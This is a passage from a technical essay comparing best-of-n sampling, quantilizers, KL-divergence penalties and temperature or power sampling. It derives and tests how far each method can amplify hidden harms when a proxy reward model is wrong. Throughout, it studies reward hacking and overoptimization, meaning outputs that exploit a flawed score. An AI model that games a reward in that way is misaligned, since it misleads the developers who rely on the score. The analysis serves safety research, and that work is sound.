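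Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result about training with human feedback, in which developers reward a model for high scores and penalize it for KL divergence from the base model. If scores under the base model are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence without being any better than the base model in true value.

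The same mathematics applies to hidden cost. Suppose the probability of a hidden cost above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, which makes the average cost 2. A cost above a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises that probability to one in 10,000 has an expected hidden cost of at least 100, but a KL divergence of only about 0.002 nats. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence about a thousand times as large, but its expected hidden cost can't exceed 32.

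Kwa and colleagues also prove that a limit on the KL divergence does limit the average harm if the distribution of harm has a light tail. Relying on KL divergence therefore requires knowing something about how the most extreme harms are distributed, whereas using the cap requires knowing only the average. This gives the cap an advantage when the concern is harms that nobody has thought of.

The KL divergence is better at ruling out one particular strange string. The same researchers ran an automated search for text that a reward model scored highly, and the highest-scoring string they found had a base probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. But harm seldom depends on one exact wording. If a whole class of harmful outputs has a combined base probability of one in a billion, producing outputs from that class 1%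 of the time adds only about 0.15 nats.

Gui and colleagues warn that KL divergence is very difficult to estimate from a limited sample, and that an optimizer can exploit errors in the estimate. They found large differences in the length of models' responses that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. The cap in best-of-n does not need to be estimated, because it is the number of draws.

### How best-of-n compares with a quantilizer

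To compare the two methods fairly, we measure how well each does on the proxy score by its mean rank. This equals the win rate, which is the probability that the method's output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution.

For best-of-n, the mean rank is n/(n + 1) when each individual output is very improbable. Beirami and colleagues explain this by imagining n + 1 draws from the base distribution, n for best-of-n and one to compare against it. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so best-of-n has the highest draw with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower the mean rank, and with two equally likely outputs it never exceeds 0.75. A q-quantilizer draws evenly from the ranks between 1 − q and 1, so its mean rank is 1 − q/2.

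Setting the two equal gives q = 2/(n + 1), so the quantilizer needs a cap of only (n + 1)/2. The table compares best-of-16 with three quantilizers, each matching it in one respect.

| Method | Ratio cap | Mean rank | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| Quantilizer with the same mean rank (q = 0.118) | 8.5 | 0.941 | 2.14 |
| Quantilizer with the same cap (q = 0.0625) | 16 | 0.969 | 2.77 |
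| Quantilizer with the same KL divergence (q = 0.160) | 6.3 | 0.920 | 1.84 |

A quantilizer gives every output above its cutoff the same ratio, which equals the cap. Best-of-16 reaches a ratio of 16 only at the very top of the ranking. It has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with a cap of 16, but a lower mean rank. The quantilizer's mean rank is 0.969, and Taylor's optimality theorem implies that no method with that cap can have a higher one.

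The ordering reverses if we judge the methods by KL divergence. To reach the same mean rank, a method that drops abruptly to zero at a cutoff needs more KL divergence than best-of-n, which declines gradually. Gui and colleagues derive the method that needs the least. It multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(b × rank) for a constant b, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. The largest difference is at n = 2, where best-of-n has a win rate of 66.7% and the optimal method with the same KL divergence has 67.6%. At n = 16, the figures are 94.12% and 94.13%.

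Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, because their result concerns a limit on the average log ratio, while Taylor's concerns a cap on every output. A small average log ratio suggests that the method preserves most of what the base model can do, such as its reasoning ability or its usual length of answer. A small cap limits the harm from any hidden cost, wherever the adversary places it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that earlier analyses of reward against KL divergence don't guarantee performance when the reward model is wrong. Gui and colleagues' result has the same limitation, because it measures wins by the score that best-of-n selects on.

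A quantilizer with a known cutoff needs 8.5 draws on average to match the mean rank of best-of-16, but estimating the cutoff for each prompt takes more draws. Best-of-n needs no cutoff and always finishes after n draws, which is a good practical reason to accept its larger cap.

Developers sometimes avoid the repeated draws by training a model to imitate best-of-n. Gui and colleagues do this with the best and worst of eight samples for each prompt, and their trained model has a high win rate while changing the length of answers relatively little. Like Carey's networks, though, it only approximates the distribution it was trained to copy, so it doesn't inherit the cap. The proof also covers only a single choice among complete outputs. If selection is repeated while one output is being written, the caps can compound.

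### The running example with sixteen draws

In the running example, the exploits score higher than every other answer and have a total base probability of 0.001. Best-of-16 returns an exploit whenever at least one appears among the sixteen candidates. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.59%, which is 15.9 times the base rate.

The effect on the stock answer depends on its score.

| Position of the stock answer | Its probability under best-of-16 | Total expected hidden cost |
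|---|---|---|
| Just below the exploits | 0.146 | 0.162 |
| Halfway down the ordinary answers | 0.000005 | 0.016 |
| Below everything else | Practically zero | 0.016 |

The first row is the worst possible ranking because all the harmful answers are at the top. Its expected hidden cost is 1 − 0.989¹⁶, or 0.162. This is slightly below the cap of 0.176, which is sixteen times the base level of 0.011, because the stock answer is common enough to appear more than once in a batch. In the other two rows, best-of-16 almost eliminates the stock answer, but the expected hidden cost is still higher than the base distribution's because the exploits alone now contribute more than both kinds of harmful answer did before.

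The quantilizer with the same mean rank has a cap of 8.5, so its expected hidden cost under the worst ranking is 0.094. It returns exploits 0.85% of the time, about half as often as best-of-16, because best-of-16 gives a higher ratio to outputs in the top 4% of the ranking, where answers that exploit the score are likely to be. Best-of-16 is safer for harmful answers ranked a little lower. At a rank of 0.89, it makes an output 2.8 times as likely, while the quantilizer makes it 8.5 times as likely. Below its cutoff at a rank of 0.88, the quantilizer is safer again because it never returns those answers.

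Best-of-16 has an advantage over methods that use the size of the score. Suppose the exploits score 10 and all other answers score between 0 and 1. A method that maximizes the expected score minus the KL divergence in nats multiplies each base probability by e^score before rescaling, so it would return an exploit at least 89% of the time. Best-of-16 would still return one 1.59% of the time, because the size of an exploit's lead over the other answers doesn't affect how often it wins.

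The guarantee weakens as n grows. In the example, no answer has a hidden cost above 1, so the bound of n × 0.011 is uninformative once n reaches 91.

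## How best-of-n behaves when the score is wrong

Best-of-n can return worse outputs than a single draw even when the expected hidden harm stays within n times its base value. The true value improves only while the proxy score rises faster than the harm. With a poor proxy score, the true value often rises for small n and then falls as n grows, which is called overoptimization.

Suppose that proxy scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that every output in the top 1% causes 1 unit of harm that the proxy doesn't measure. Best-of-n then has an expected proxy score of n/(n + 1) and returns a harmful output with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

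| n | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Limit from the cap | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.086 | 0.09 | 0.814 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.149 | 0.16 | 0.793 |
| 69 | 0.986 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.486 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.866 | 2.00 | 0.129 |

The hidden cost stays within its limit in every row, but best-of-n does slightly worse with 69 draws than with one. Going from 9 draws to 200 raises the proxy score by less than 0.1 and the hidden cost by 0.78.

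If we knew only that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is 0.01, we could guarantee a true value of n/(n + 1) − 0.01n from best-of-n. This is highest at n = 9, where it equals 0.81. The best quantilizer has a q of about 0.14 and guarantees 0.86.

### How large the average error can become

The cap on hidden cost applies only when that cost is zero or positive. A second bound allows errors in either direction. It uses the score's root-mean-square error, ε, the square root of the average squared difference between proxy score and true value under the base distribution. Developers can estimate ε by checking the true value of a sample of ordinary outputs.

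Write e(x) for the error on output x and w(x) for its probability ratio under best-of-n. The average size of the error under best-of-n is Σ p(x)w(x)|e(x)|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ p(x)w(x)|e(x)| ≤ √[Σ p(x)w(x)²] × √[Σ p(x)e(x)²].

The last factor is ε. When single outputs are very improbable, an output at rank u has a ratio of n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of its square over all ranks from 0 to 1 is n²/(2n − 1). Therefore

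average error under best-of-n ≤ ε × √[n²/(2n − 1)].

At n = 16 the limit is 2.87ε. For large n the factor is close to √(n/2), so quadrupling the number of draws roughly doubles the limit. Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n (the average squared ratio minus 1) shows that the limit still holds when some outputs are common.

Which bound is tighter depends on how the errors are distributed. If the score is wrong by 0.1 on every output, the root-mean-square bound at n = 16 is 0.29, while the cap is 1.6. In the running example, where the errors are rare and large, ε is √0.011, or about 0.105, so the root-mean-square bound is 0.30, while the cap is 0.176. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed hidden cost, the average squared cost is infinite, so only the cap gives a limit.

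The average true value is certain to improve if the average proxy score rises by more than the average error can. The same method shows that the average error can rise by at most ε(n − 1)/√(2n − 1), which is 2.69ε at n = 16. With evenly spread scores, best-of-16 raises the average proxy score by 0.44, so the average true value is certain to improve if ε is below 0.16.

More draws make this harder to guarantee. Mroueh proves that if the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the proxy score can rise by at most σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence. This limit grows from 1.92σ for 16 draws to 3.02σ for 256, while the limit on the average error grows from 2.87ε to 11.3ε.

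### Coverage and the best n

To find how well any method could do with the same flawed score, Huang and colleagues measure each method against a comparator, a distribution over outputs whose true value we would like to match. They define the comparator's coverage, C, as the comparator's probability for an output divided by the base model's, averaged over outputs drawn from the comparator. Suppose one in twenty of the base model's answers to a math problem is correct, and the comparator copies the base model but gives only the correct answers. The comparator makes each correct answer 20 times as likely as the base model does, so C is 20. Despite the name, a large C means that the base model covers the comparator's outputs poorly. The factor n²/(2n − 1) in the error bound is the coverage of best-of-n.

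Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the base distribution allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the comparator's true value by at least

¼ × ε × √C.

For C = 16 this is ε. More computation can't remove the shortfall, because the method uses only the proxy score and has no information about where that score is wrong.

For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

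R × C × ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

where R is the highest possible score and n is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second grows because the winner is more likely to owe its place to an error. The two balance when n is roughly

[R × C × ln(R/ε)/ε]^(2/3).

Beyond this critical n, the guarantee gets worse. Even at the best n, the upper bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce this bound by a factor of about 100, while the lower limit for all methods would fall by a factor of 1,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no choice of n does better, so a tighter proof for best-of-n could not close the gap.

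Best-of-n does much better if the comparator has a small ratio cap as well as a small average ratio. With n somewhat larger than that cap, best-of-n's shortfall is close to the limit for all methods. Problems with right and wrong answers often fit this description. The comparator in the math example makes every correct answer 20 times as likely, so its cap and average ratio are both 20. A developer would still have to find the right n, which can differ between prompts and depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly.

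Huang and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on n in this way. Each output's probability ratio is proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff λ:

w(x) = max[0, (score − λ)/β].

The developer chooses β, and the program sets λ so that the probabilities sum to 1. If scores lie between 0 and R, no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. Drawing more samples brings the program closer to this distribution but doesn't raise the cap. With the right β, the method's shortfall is within a constant factor of the lower limit for all methods.

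### Experiments with imperfect reward models

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured overoptimization in language models. According to Mroueh, they compared a "gold" reward, which stood in for human preference, with a proxy trained to predict it. For both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the proxy score rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

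Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, counting an answer as correct if its final number was right. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem with each base model and drew batches of different sizes from them. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose and then declined as the batches grew. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single draw for OASST and for ARMO-RM, the largest reward model they tried.

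| Base model | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, their method | ARMO-RM, best-of-8,192 | ARMO-RM, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Best-of-8,192 made every base model worse with OASST and better with ARMO-RM. In one problem the researchers examined closely, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-n would always return a correct answer if n were large enough. The quality of the reward model mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison favors the new method because the researchers tuned β but kept n at 8,192. They found that best-of-n performed about as well when n was well chosen.

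### Why the tail of the error matters

Most of the theorems by Kwa and colleagues, including the one described earlier, are about KL divergence and don't describe best-of-n. But two are about choosing at random among the outputs that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does.

Those two theorems carry over to best-of-n. If no two outputs have the same score, the winner of n draws is a random output from the base distribution that scores above the runner-up. The runner-up's score acts as the threshold, which rises as n grows.

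Both theorems assume that the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value returns to the base average as the threshold rises. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, so it is not evidence that the output is good. Best-of-n with a very large n would be no better on average than a single draw and would use far more compute.

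If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as n increases. For example, suppose the true value and the error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true value. Best-of-16 raises the expected true value by 1.25, and best-of-1,000 raises it by 2.29.

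Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by generating 16,000 responses with a Llama 7B chat model and scoring them with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that the errors have a light tail too. However, they measured scores, not errors, and 16,000 samples give little evidence about outputs much rarer than one in 16,000. The limited sample size matters less for best-of-16, which seldom returns anything so rare.

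A light tail isn't enough if the errors depend on the true value, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the errors probably do. If they were independent, a better output would always be at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given threshold, so best-of-n could never do worse on average than a single draw. Best-of-8,192 with OASST did worse for all four base models, so OASST's errors must favor wrong answers on at least some problems.

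### Choosing n in advance

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the n at which the true value peaks. They describe the true value as a function r(u) of an output's proxy rank u. The expected true value under best-of-n is then

f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with the integral taken from 0 to 1. A larger n moves weight toward higher ranks. If r rises up to some rank and falls above it, f has at most one peak. Because r falls at the top of the ranking, a large enough n always causes overoptimization. If r starts to fall at a low rank, the best choice may be a single draw.

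Khalaf and colleagues incorrectly claim that, for any bounded true value, the expected true value has at most one turning point as n grows. Suppose that outputs with score ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99 have a true value of 1, and all others have a true value of 0. The expected true value rises from 0.41 with one draw to 0.63 with three, falls to 0.29 with 25, and rises again to 0.95 with 300. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. A developer who sees the expected true value start to fall therefore can't assume that it will keep falling, unless true value has only one peak as a function of score rank.

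At a peak, the slope of f is zero, which gives the condition

∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation for n numerically. It requires a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true values, and it first converts the proxy scores to ranks. Because true values are hard to obtain, the researchers suggest measuring them once for calibration, for instance with a stronger reward model that would be too slow for everyday use.

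One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the true value set to fall as the proxy score rose in the top part of the ranking. Best-of-n overoptimized, and HedgeTune found the point where the true value peaked. Even when the score was misleading only in the top 5%, a softened version of best-of-n with a tuned setting did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

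A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters. The researchers trained them on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, which also defined the true value. In some runs, they added noise to 25% of the labels. In the runs that overoptimized, a well-chosen n reached the peak true value and avoided the decline at larger n. Where the proxy's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's throughout, sampling from the base distribution worked best. These results show how to avoid overoptimization as measured by AlpacaRM, whose scores may differ from people's judgments.

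### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Another approach is to keep n large and lower the scores of outputs on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on responses from the base model. The predictor should be accurate on responses like those it trained on and inaccurate on unusual ones. Its squared prediction error therefore serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, and the program picks the response with the highest value of

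proxy score − λ × squared prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is still a choice among n draws from the base distribution, so the cap of n applies to it as well.

They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model, using up to 512 draws. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell below shows peak accuracy over all n, then accuracy at n = 512.

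| Task | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced overoptimization in all three tasks but didn't eliminate it. In Yu and colleagues' figures, the combined rule's accuracy on GSM8K falls 1.5 percentage points from its peak, although they describe accuracy on that task as rising steadily with n. The reward model's features also seem to matter. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's features instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best penalty based on the reward model.

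On the two harder tasks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The penalty alone, which always selects the most familiar response, gave 22.1% accuracy on BigBench-Hard at n = 512, compared with 1.7% for the reward model's score alone.

In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer was a long, step-by-step solution to a laundry problem that reached 50 pounds instead of the correct 100. It also did not follow the required format, which probably made it unfamiliar to the predictor.

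This kind of penalty is unlikely to catch a mistake that the base model makes often. In the running example, the stock answer would appear many times among the model's own answers, so a predictor trained on them would probably give it only a small penalty.

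## Temperature scaling: reweighting by the model's own likelihood

Temperature scaling lacks the quantilizer's guarantee. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs even more likely, and the temperature alone does not limit the factor by which their probability grows. This can still reduce harm, because individually improbable outputs become less likely. But a mistake that many people make in the same words can go from 1% of answers to 99%.

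### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole outputs

Let α stand for 1/T, so that a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to α = 2. Token-level temperature applies this power and rescales at every step, while the power distribution does both only once, on whole outputs, and gives an output y the probability

p(y)^α / Z, where Z = Σ p(y)^α

and the sum runs over all outputs. Karan and Du describe it as a common misconception that the two are equivalent, and give a counterexample with outputs of two tokens. The probabilities in their example sum to 0.9, so the ones below are slightly different.

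| Output | Base distribution | Power distribution, α = 2 | Token-level temperature, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.553 | 0.382 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.309 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.309 |

The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole outputs, 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. The one output that starts with a then has more weight than the two that start with b combined, so a becomes the more likely first token. Lowering the token-level temperature instead squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.44 and 0.56. This makes b even more likely, so the output that starts with a becomes less likely, although it was the most likely output to begin with.

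*Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to the rescaling. Under token-level temperature, an output of k tokens has probability

p(y)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₖ),

where Zₜ is the sum of the powered next-token probabilities at step t. Each Zₜ depends on the tokens before it. After a, only one token can follow, so Z₂ is 1. After b, two tokens are equally likely, so Z₂ is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the weight of every output that starts with b. The two methods agree only when the product of these terms is the same for every output, as it is when each token is independent of the ones before it.

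To sample from the power distribution one token at a time, a program would have to correct for this. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the correction is to multiply each token's low-temperature weight by

Σ p(rest of the output | token)^α,

summed over every way the output could continue. In the example this factor is 1 for a and 0.5 for b. At the last token nothing remains to be written, and the two methods coincide. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the same factor through Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. If a token leads to N equally likely continuations, the factor is N^(1−α). At α = 2, a token with 10,000 equally likely continuations therefore has its weight divided by 10,000.

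Token-by-token temperature scaling and the power distribution can therefore differ almost completely. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves this with a case in which one first token has a single continuation and the other has many. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 1/11, followed by a fixed ending, and *b* with probability 10/11, followed by one of 10,000 equally likely endings. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of *a* from 9% to 1%, while the power distribution at α = 2 raises it to 99%.

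A language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute Z, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probabilities of two outputs. Their program writes some text, picks a position at random, rewrites everything after it, and then decides whether to keep the new version. If it rewrote the whole output each time by sampling from the base model, it would keep the new version with probability

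min[1, (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1)].

At α = 2, a new output half as likely as the old one would replace it half the time. After enough rounds, the current output follows the power distribution. Karan and Du instead rewrite with a low-temperature version of the model, for ten rounds on each block of 192 tokens. On math problems, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The formulas below describe the distribution that such programs converge to, and a short run may not get close to it.

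### How much one output can gain

The probability ratio of the power distribution is

p(y)^(α−1) / Z.

At α = 2, Z is the sum of the squared base probabilities, which is the probability that two independent draws are identical. In principle, a program could sample from the sharpened distribution by drawing two outputs, returning one if they match word for word, and otherwise starting again. Sharpening therefore raises the probability of outputs that the model tends to repeat exactly.

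The ratio at α = 2 is p(y)/Z, so outputs with a base probability above Z become more likely and the others become less likely. If every harmful output has a base probability below Z, the expected hidden cost cannot rise. This is not guaranteed if any harmful output has a base probability above Z.

The temperature also doesn't limit how far the probabilities of those outputs can rise. For a base distribution with M possible outputs, α = 2 can multiply an output's probability by at most (√M + 1)/2. This maximum occurs when one output has a base probability of 1/√M and the others share the rest equally. The limit is 1.5 for four outputs and 500.5 for a million. A language model has so many possible outputs that the limit is too large to matter in practice.

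For a given base distribution, temperature scaling can multiply the probability of the most likely output by at most 1 divided by its base probability, since the new probability can't exceed 1. A program that always returned that output would reach this limit, so even the strictest general limit is no better than the one for a pure maximizer.

Long outputs make the problem worse because the ratios of new to old probability multiply across tokens. Suppose each token in a text is one of two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, independently of the others. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises 0.9 to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, an increase by a factor of 1.0976 per token. The table shows the effect on the text made up entirely of the likelier token. Token-level temperature gives the same results here because the tokens are independent.

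| Length in tokens | Ratio of the most likely output | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| 100 | about 11,000 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 66 |

For 100-token outputs, temperature scaling raises the probability of the most likely text from 0.00003 to 0.29. Best-of-n reaches the same KL divergence, 6.6 nats, at about 2,060 draws, where it can multiply an output's probability by at most 2,060. This cap doesn't depend on the output's length.

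A fixed temperature also has very different effects on different prompts. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that when α is close to 1, the KL divergence of the power distribution is approximately

(α − 1)²/2 × the variance of ln p(y) under the base distribution.

If all outputs are equally likely, the variance is zero and α has no effect. For the 100-token text above, the variance is 43, and the formula gives 0.22 nats at α = 1.1 (the exact value is 0.19). The same α can therefore barely change the answers to one prompt but leave only a few stock phrases for another.

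Temperature scaling puts no cap on how much an output's probability can grow, because it uses the size of the likelihood, which can differ between two outputs by any factor. Yang and colleagues propose a form of sharpening that has a cap because it uses an output's likelihood rank within its prompt instead. It multiplies each base probability by e^(βs) before rescaling, where s rises from 0 for the least likely outputs to 1 at a chosen rank and stays at 1 above it. Every multiplier lies between 1 and e^β, so no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^β, which is about 2.7 for β = 1. Quantilization has the same kind of cap, though Yang and colleagues designed their method to preserve the variety of a model's answers.

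### When sharpening reduces harm

Without a cap, we need to know which outputs are harmful to predict what sharpening does to them. Under the power distribution, the expected hidden cost is

C(α) = Σ p(y)^α c(y) / Σ p(y)^α.

The derivative of p(y)^α with respect to α is p(y)^α × ln p(y). Applying the quotient rule gives

dC/dα = average of [c(y) × ln p(y)] − [average of c(y)] × [average of ln p(y)],

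with all averages taken under the power distribution at the current α. The right side is the covariance between cost and log-likelihood. It is positive if costly outputs tend to be more likely than the rest, and negative if they tend to be less likely. Tomihari and Sato prove the same rule for any measure of an output's value.

When every output has a cost of either 0 or 1, the rule becomes easier to read. If h is the current probability of a harmful output, then

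dC/dα = h(1 − h) × (average ln p of harmful outputs − average ln p of harmless outputs).

The direction depends on the probabilities of individual outputs, not on the total probability of each group. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with several correct solutions that lose to a single wrong one. Suppose three correct solutions have a probability of 0.2 each, one wrong solution has 0.3, and many rare answers share the remaining 0.1. Under the base model, the correct solutions together are twice as likely as the wrong one. At α = 4, the wrong solution has a probability of about 0.63 and the correct ones together have about 0.37.

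Tomihari and Sato tested the rule on competition math problems, using invented rewards whose correlation with log-likelihood ranged from negative to positive. The gain from power sampling roughly tracked the covariance. Because they constructed the rewards, the test confirms the mathematics and the sampler but doesn't show how often likelihood and correctness are correlated. They also sampled from an untrained model with random weights. Power sampling raised the average log-likelihood per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero. The rule predicts this, since the covariance is zero when every answer is wrong.

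The covariance can change sign as α grows, so the effect of slight sharpening is a poor guide to the effect of stronger sharpening. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 0.1, ten wrong answers have 0.05 each, and 400 other correct answers have 0.001 each. The base model is right half the time. At α = 2, accuracy falls to 29%, because probability shifts from the 400 rare correct answers to the wrong ones. At α = 4, it rises to 62%, because probability shifts from the wrong answers to the most likely answer, which is correct. The total change in accuracy is the integral of the covariance from 1 to α.

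### The running example under the power distribution

In the running example, the stock answer has a base probability of 0.01, and every other answer, harmful or not, has a base probability of about one in a million.

| | Base (α = 1) | α = 1.25 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 98.9% | 90.7% | 49.6% | 1.0% |
| Stock answer | 1% | 9.2% | 50.4% | 99.0% |
| Exploits | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
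| Expected hidden cost | 0.011 | 0.093 | 0.504 | 0.990 |

At α = 2, the expected hidden cost is ninety times its base level. Two draws from the base distribution both give the stock answer once in 10,000 attempts, but they give the same sound answer only about once in a million. Nearly all matching pairs are therefore the stock answer, even though sound answers are 99 times as common as the stock answer in the base distribution.

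The exploits become about a hundred times rarer because the stock answer displaces them. Their harmfulness plays no part, since the stock answer displaces ordinary answers at nearly the same rate. If we removed it from the base distribution, exploits would still make up about 0.1% of answers at α = 2. In practice, an exploit that relies on an unusual string of words would lose probability to ordinary phrasing, while one that follows a familiar template could gain.

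If the stock answer were correct, only the exploits would do harm, and by the same calculation sharpening would reduce the expected hidden harm from 0.001 to 0.00001. A developer who lowers the temperature assumes that the model's most frequent answers are right. This has worked on some math and coding benchmarks.

A sampler that stops early may do less damage than the table suggests. If the simplified version of Metropolis–Hastings that rewrites the whole answer from the base model stops after ten rewrites, it has made eleven draws from the base distribution and returns one of them. By the same argument as for best-of-n, its cap is 11. It returns the stock answer about 10% of the time, even if α is 2. Karan and Du's own sampler has no such cap, because it draws its rewrites from a low-temperature model.

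The rank-based method of Yang and colleagues would leave the running example unchanged. They stop increasing the multiplier at a rank of 0.75, and every answer in the example ranks above that, so all the answers get the same multiplier. Ordinary answers are tied at a rank of 0.989, because answers no more likely than they are make up that share of the base distribution, and the other answers rank higher.

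### The same mistake under token-level temperature

The power distribution depends only on the probabilities of whole answers. Under token-level temperature, the same stock answer can become rarer or more common, depending on the alternatives at each step. In each row below, the stock answer has a base probability of 0.01, and each of its tokens after the steps shown has probability 1.

| Where the stock answer departs from the others | Its probability at T = 0.5 |
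|---|---|
| One token at 0.01, against a single alternative at 0.99 | 0.01% |
| One token at 0.01, against 990 alternatives at 0.001 each | 9.2% |
| Two tokens at 0.1 each, both against 900 alternatives at 0.001 each | 84% |

In all three cases, the power distribution at α = 2 gives the stock answer a probability of 99%.

The first row could describe a model that begins every answer with "Summers are warmer because the Earth is" and then writes "tilted" 99% of the time and "closer" 1% of the time. Squaring turns odds of 99 to 1 into 9,801 to 1, so a lower temperature nearly eliminates the mistake. In the second row, good answers begin in many ways, and the stock answer has the most likely first word even though it is only 1% likely. Squaring makes it 100 times as likely as each alternative, up from 10 times. The third row has the same kind of lead at two steps, and the gains multiply.

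The covariance rule has a version for token-level temperature. The rate of change of expected cost is still a covariance with cost, but log-likelihood gives way to

Σ [ln p(token) − average ln p at that step],

where the sum runs over the tokens in the output and each average is taken under the sharpened next-token distribution. An output gains if its tokens are likelier than the average choice at the same point. At α = 1, the sum for the stock answer is −4.5 in the first row, 2.3 in the second and 8.3 in the third, so the expected cost from the stock answer falls in the first case and rises in the other two.

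Token-level temperature thus protects better than the power distribution against mistakes that compete with one dominant correct choice. It does little against a cliché in which each token is the most likely next one. Many popular misconceptions probably have this form, since people repeat them in nearly fixed wording while correct explanations vary.

Token-level temperature can also make an output more likely when the power distribution would make it less likely. In the example with outputs ab, ba and bb, this happens to both outputs that start with b. If ba were the only harmful output, the probability of a harmful output would fall from 0.28 to 0.22 under the power distribution and rise to 0.31 under token-level temperature. A safety test of one method is therefore weak evidence about the other, even at the same α.

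### Temperatures above 1

Raising the temperature above 1 makes α less than 1. The probability ratio of the power distribution becomes

1 / [Z × p(y)^(1−α)],

which grows without limit as p(y) shrinks. Low temperatures multiply the most likely outputs, and high temperatures multiply the least likely ones. The covariance rule holds for any α above zero, as Tomihari and Sato prove, so lowering α reduces harm wherever raising it would increase harm.

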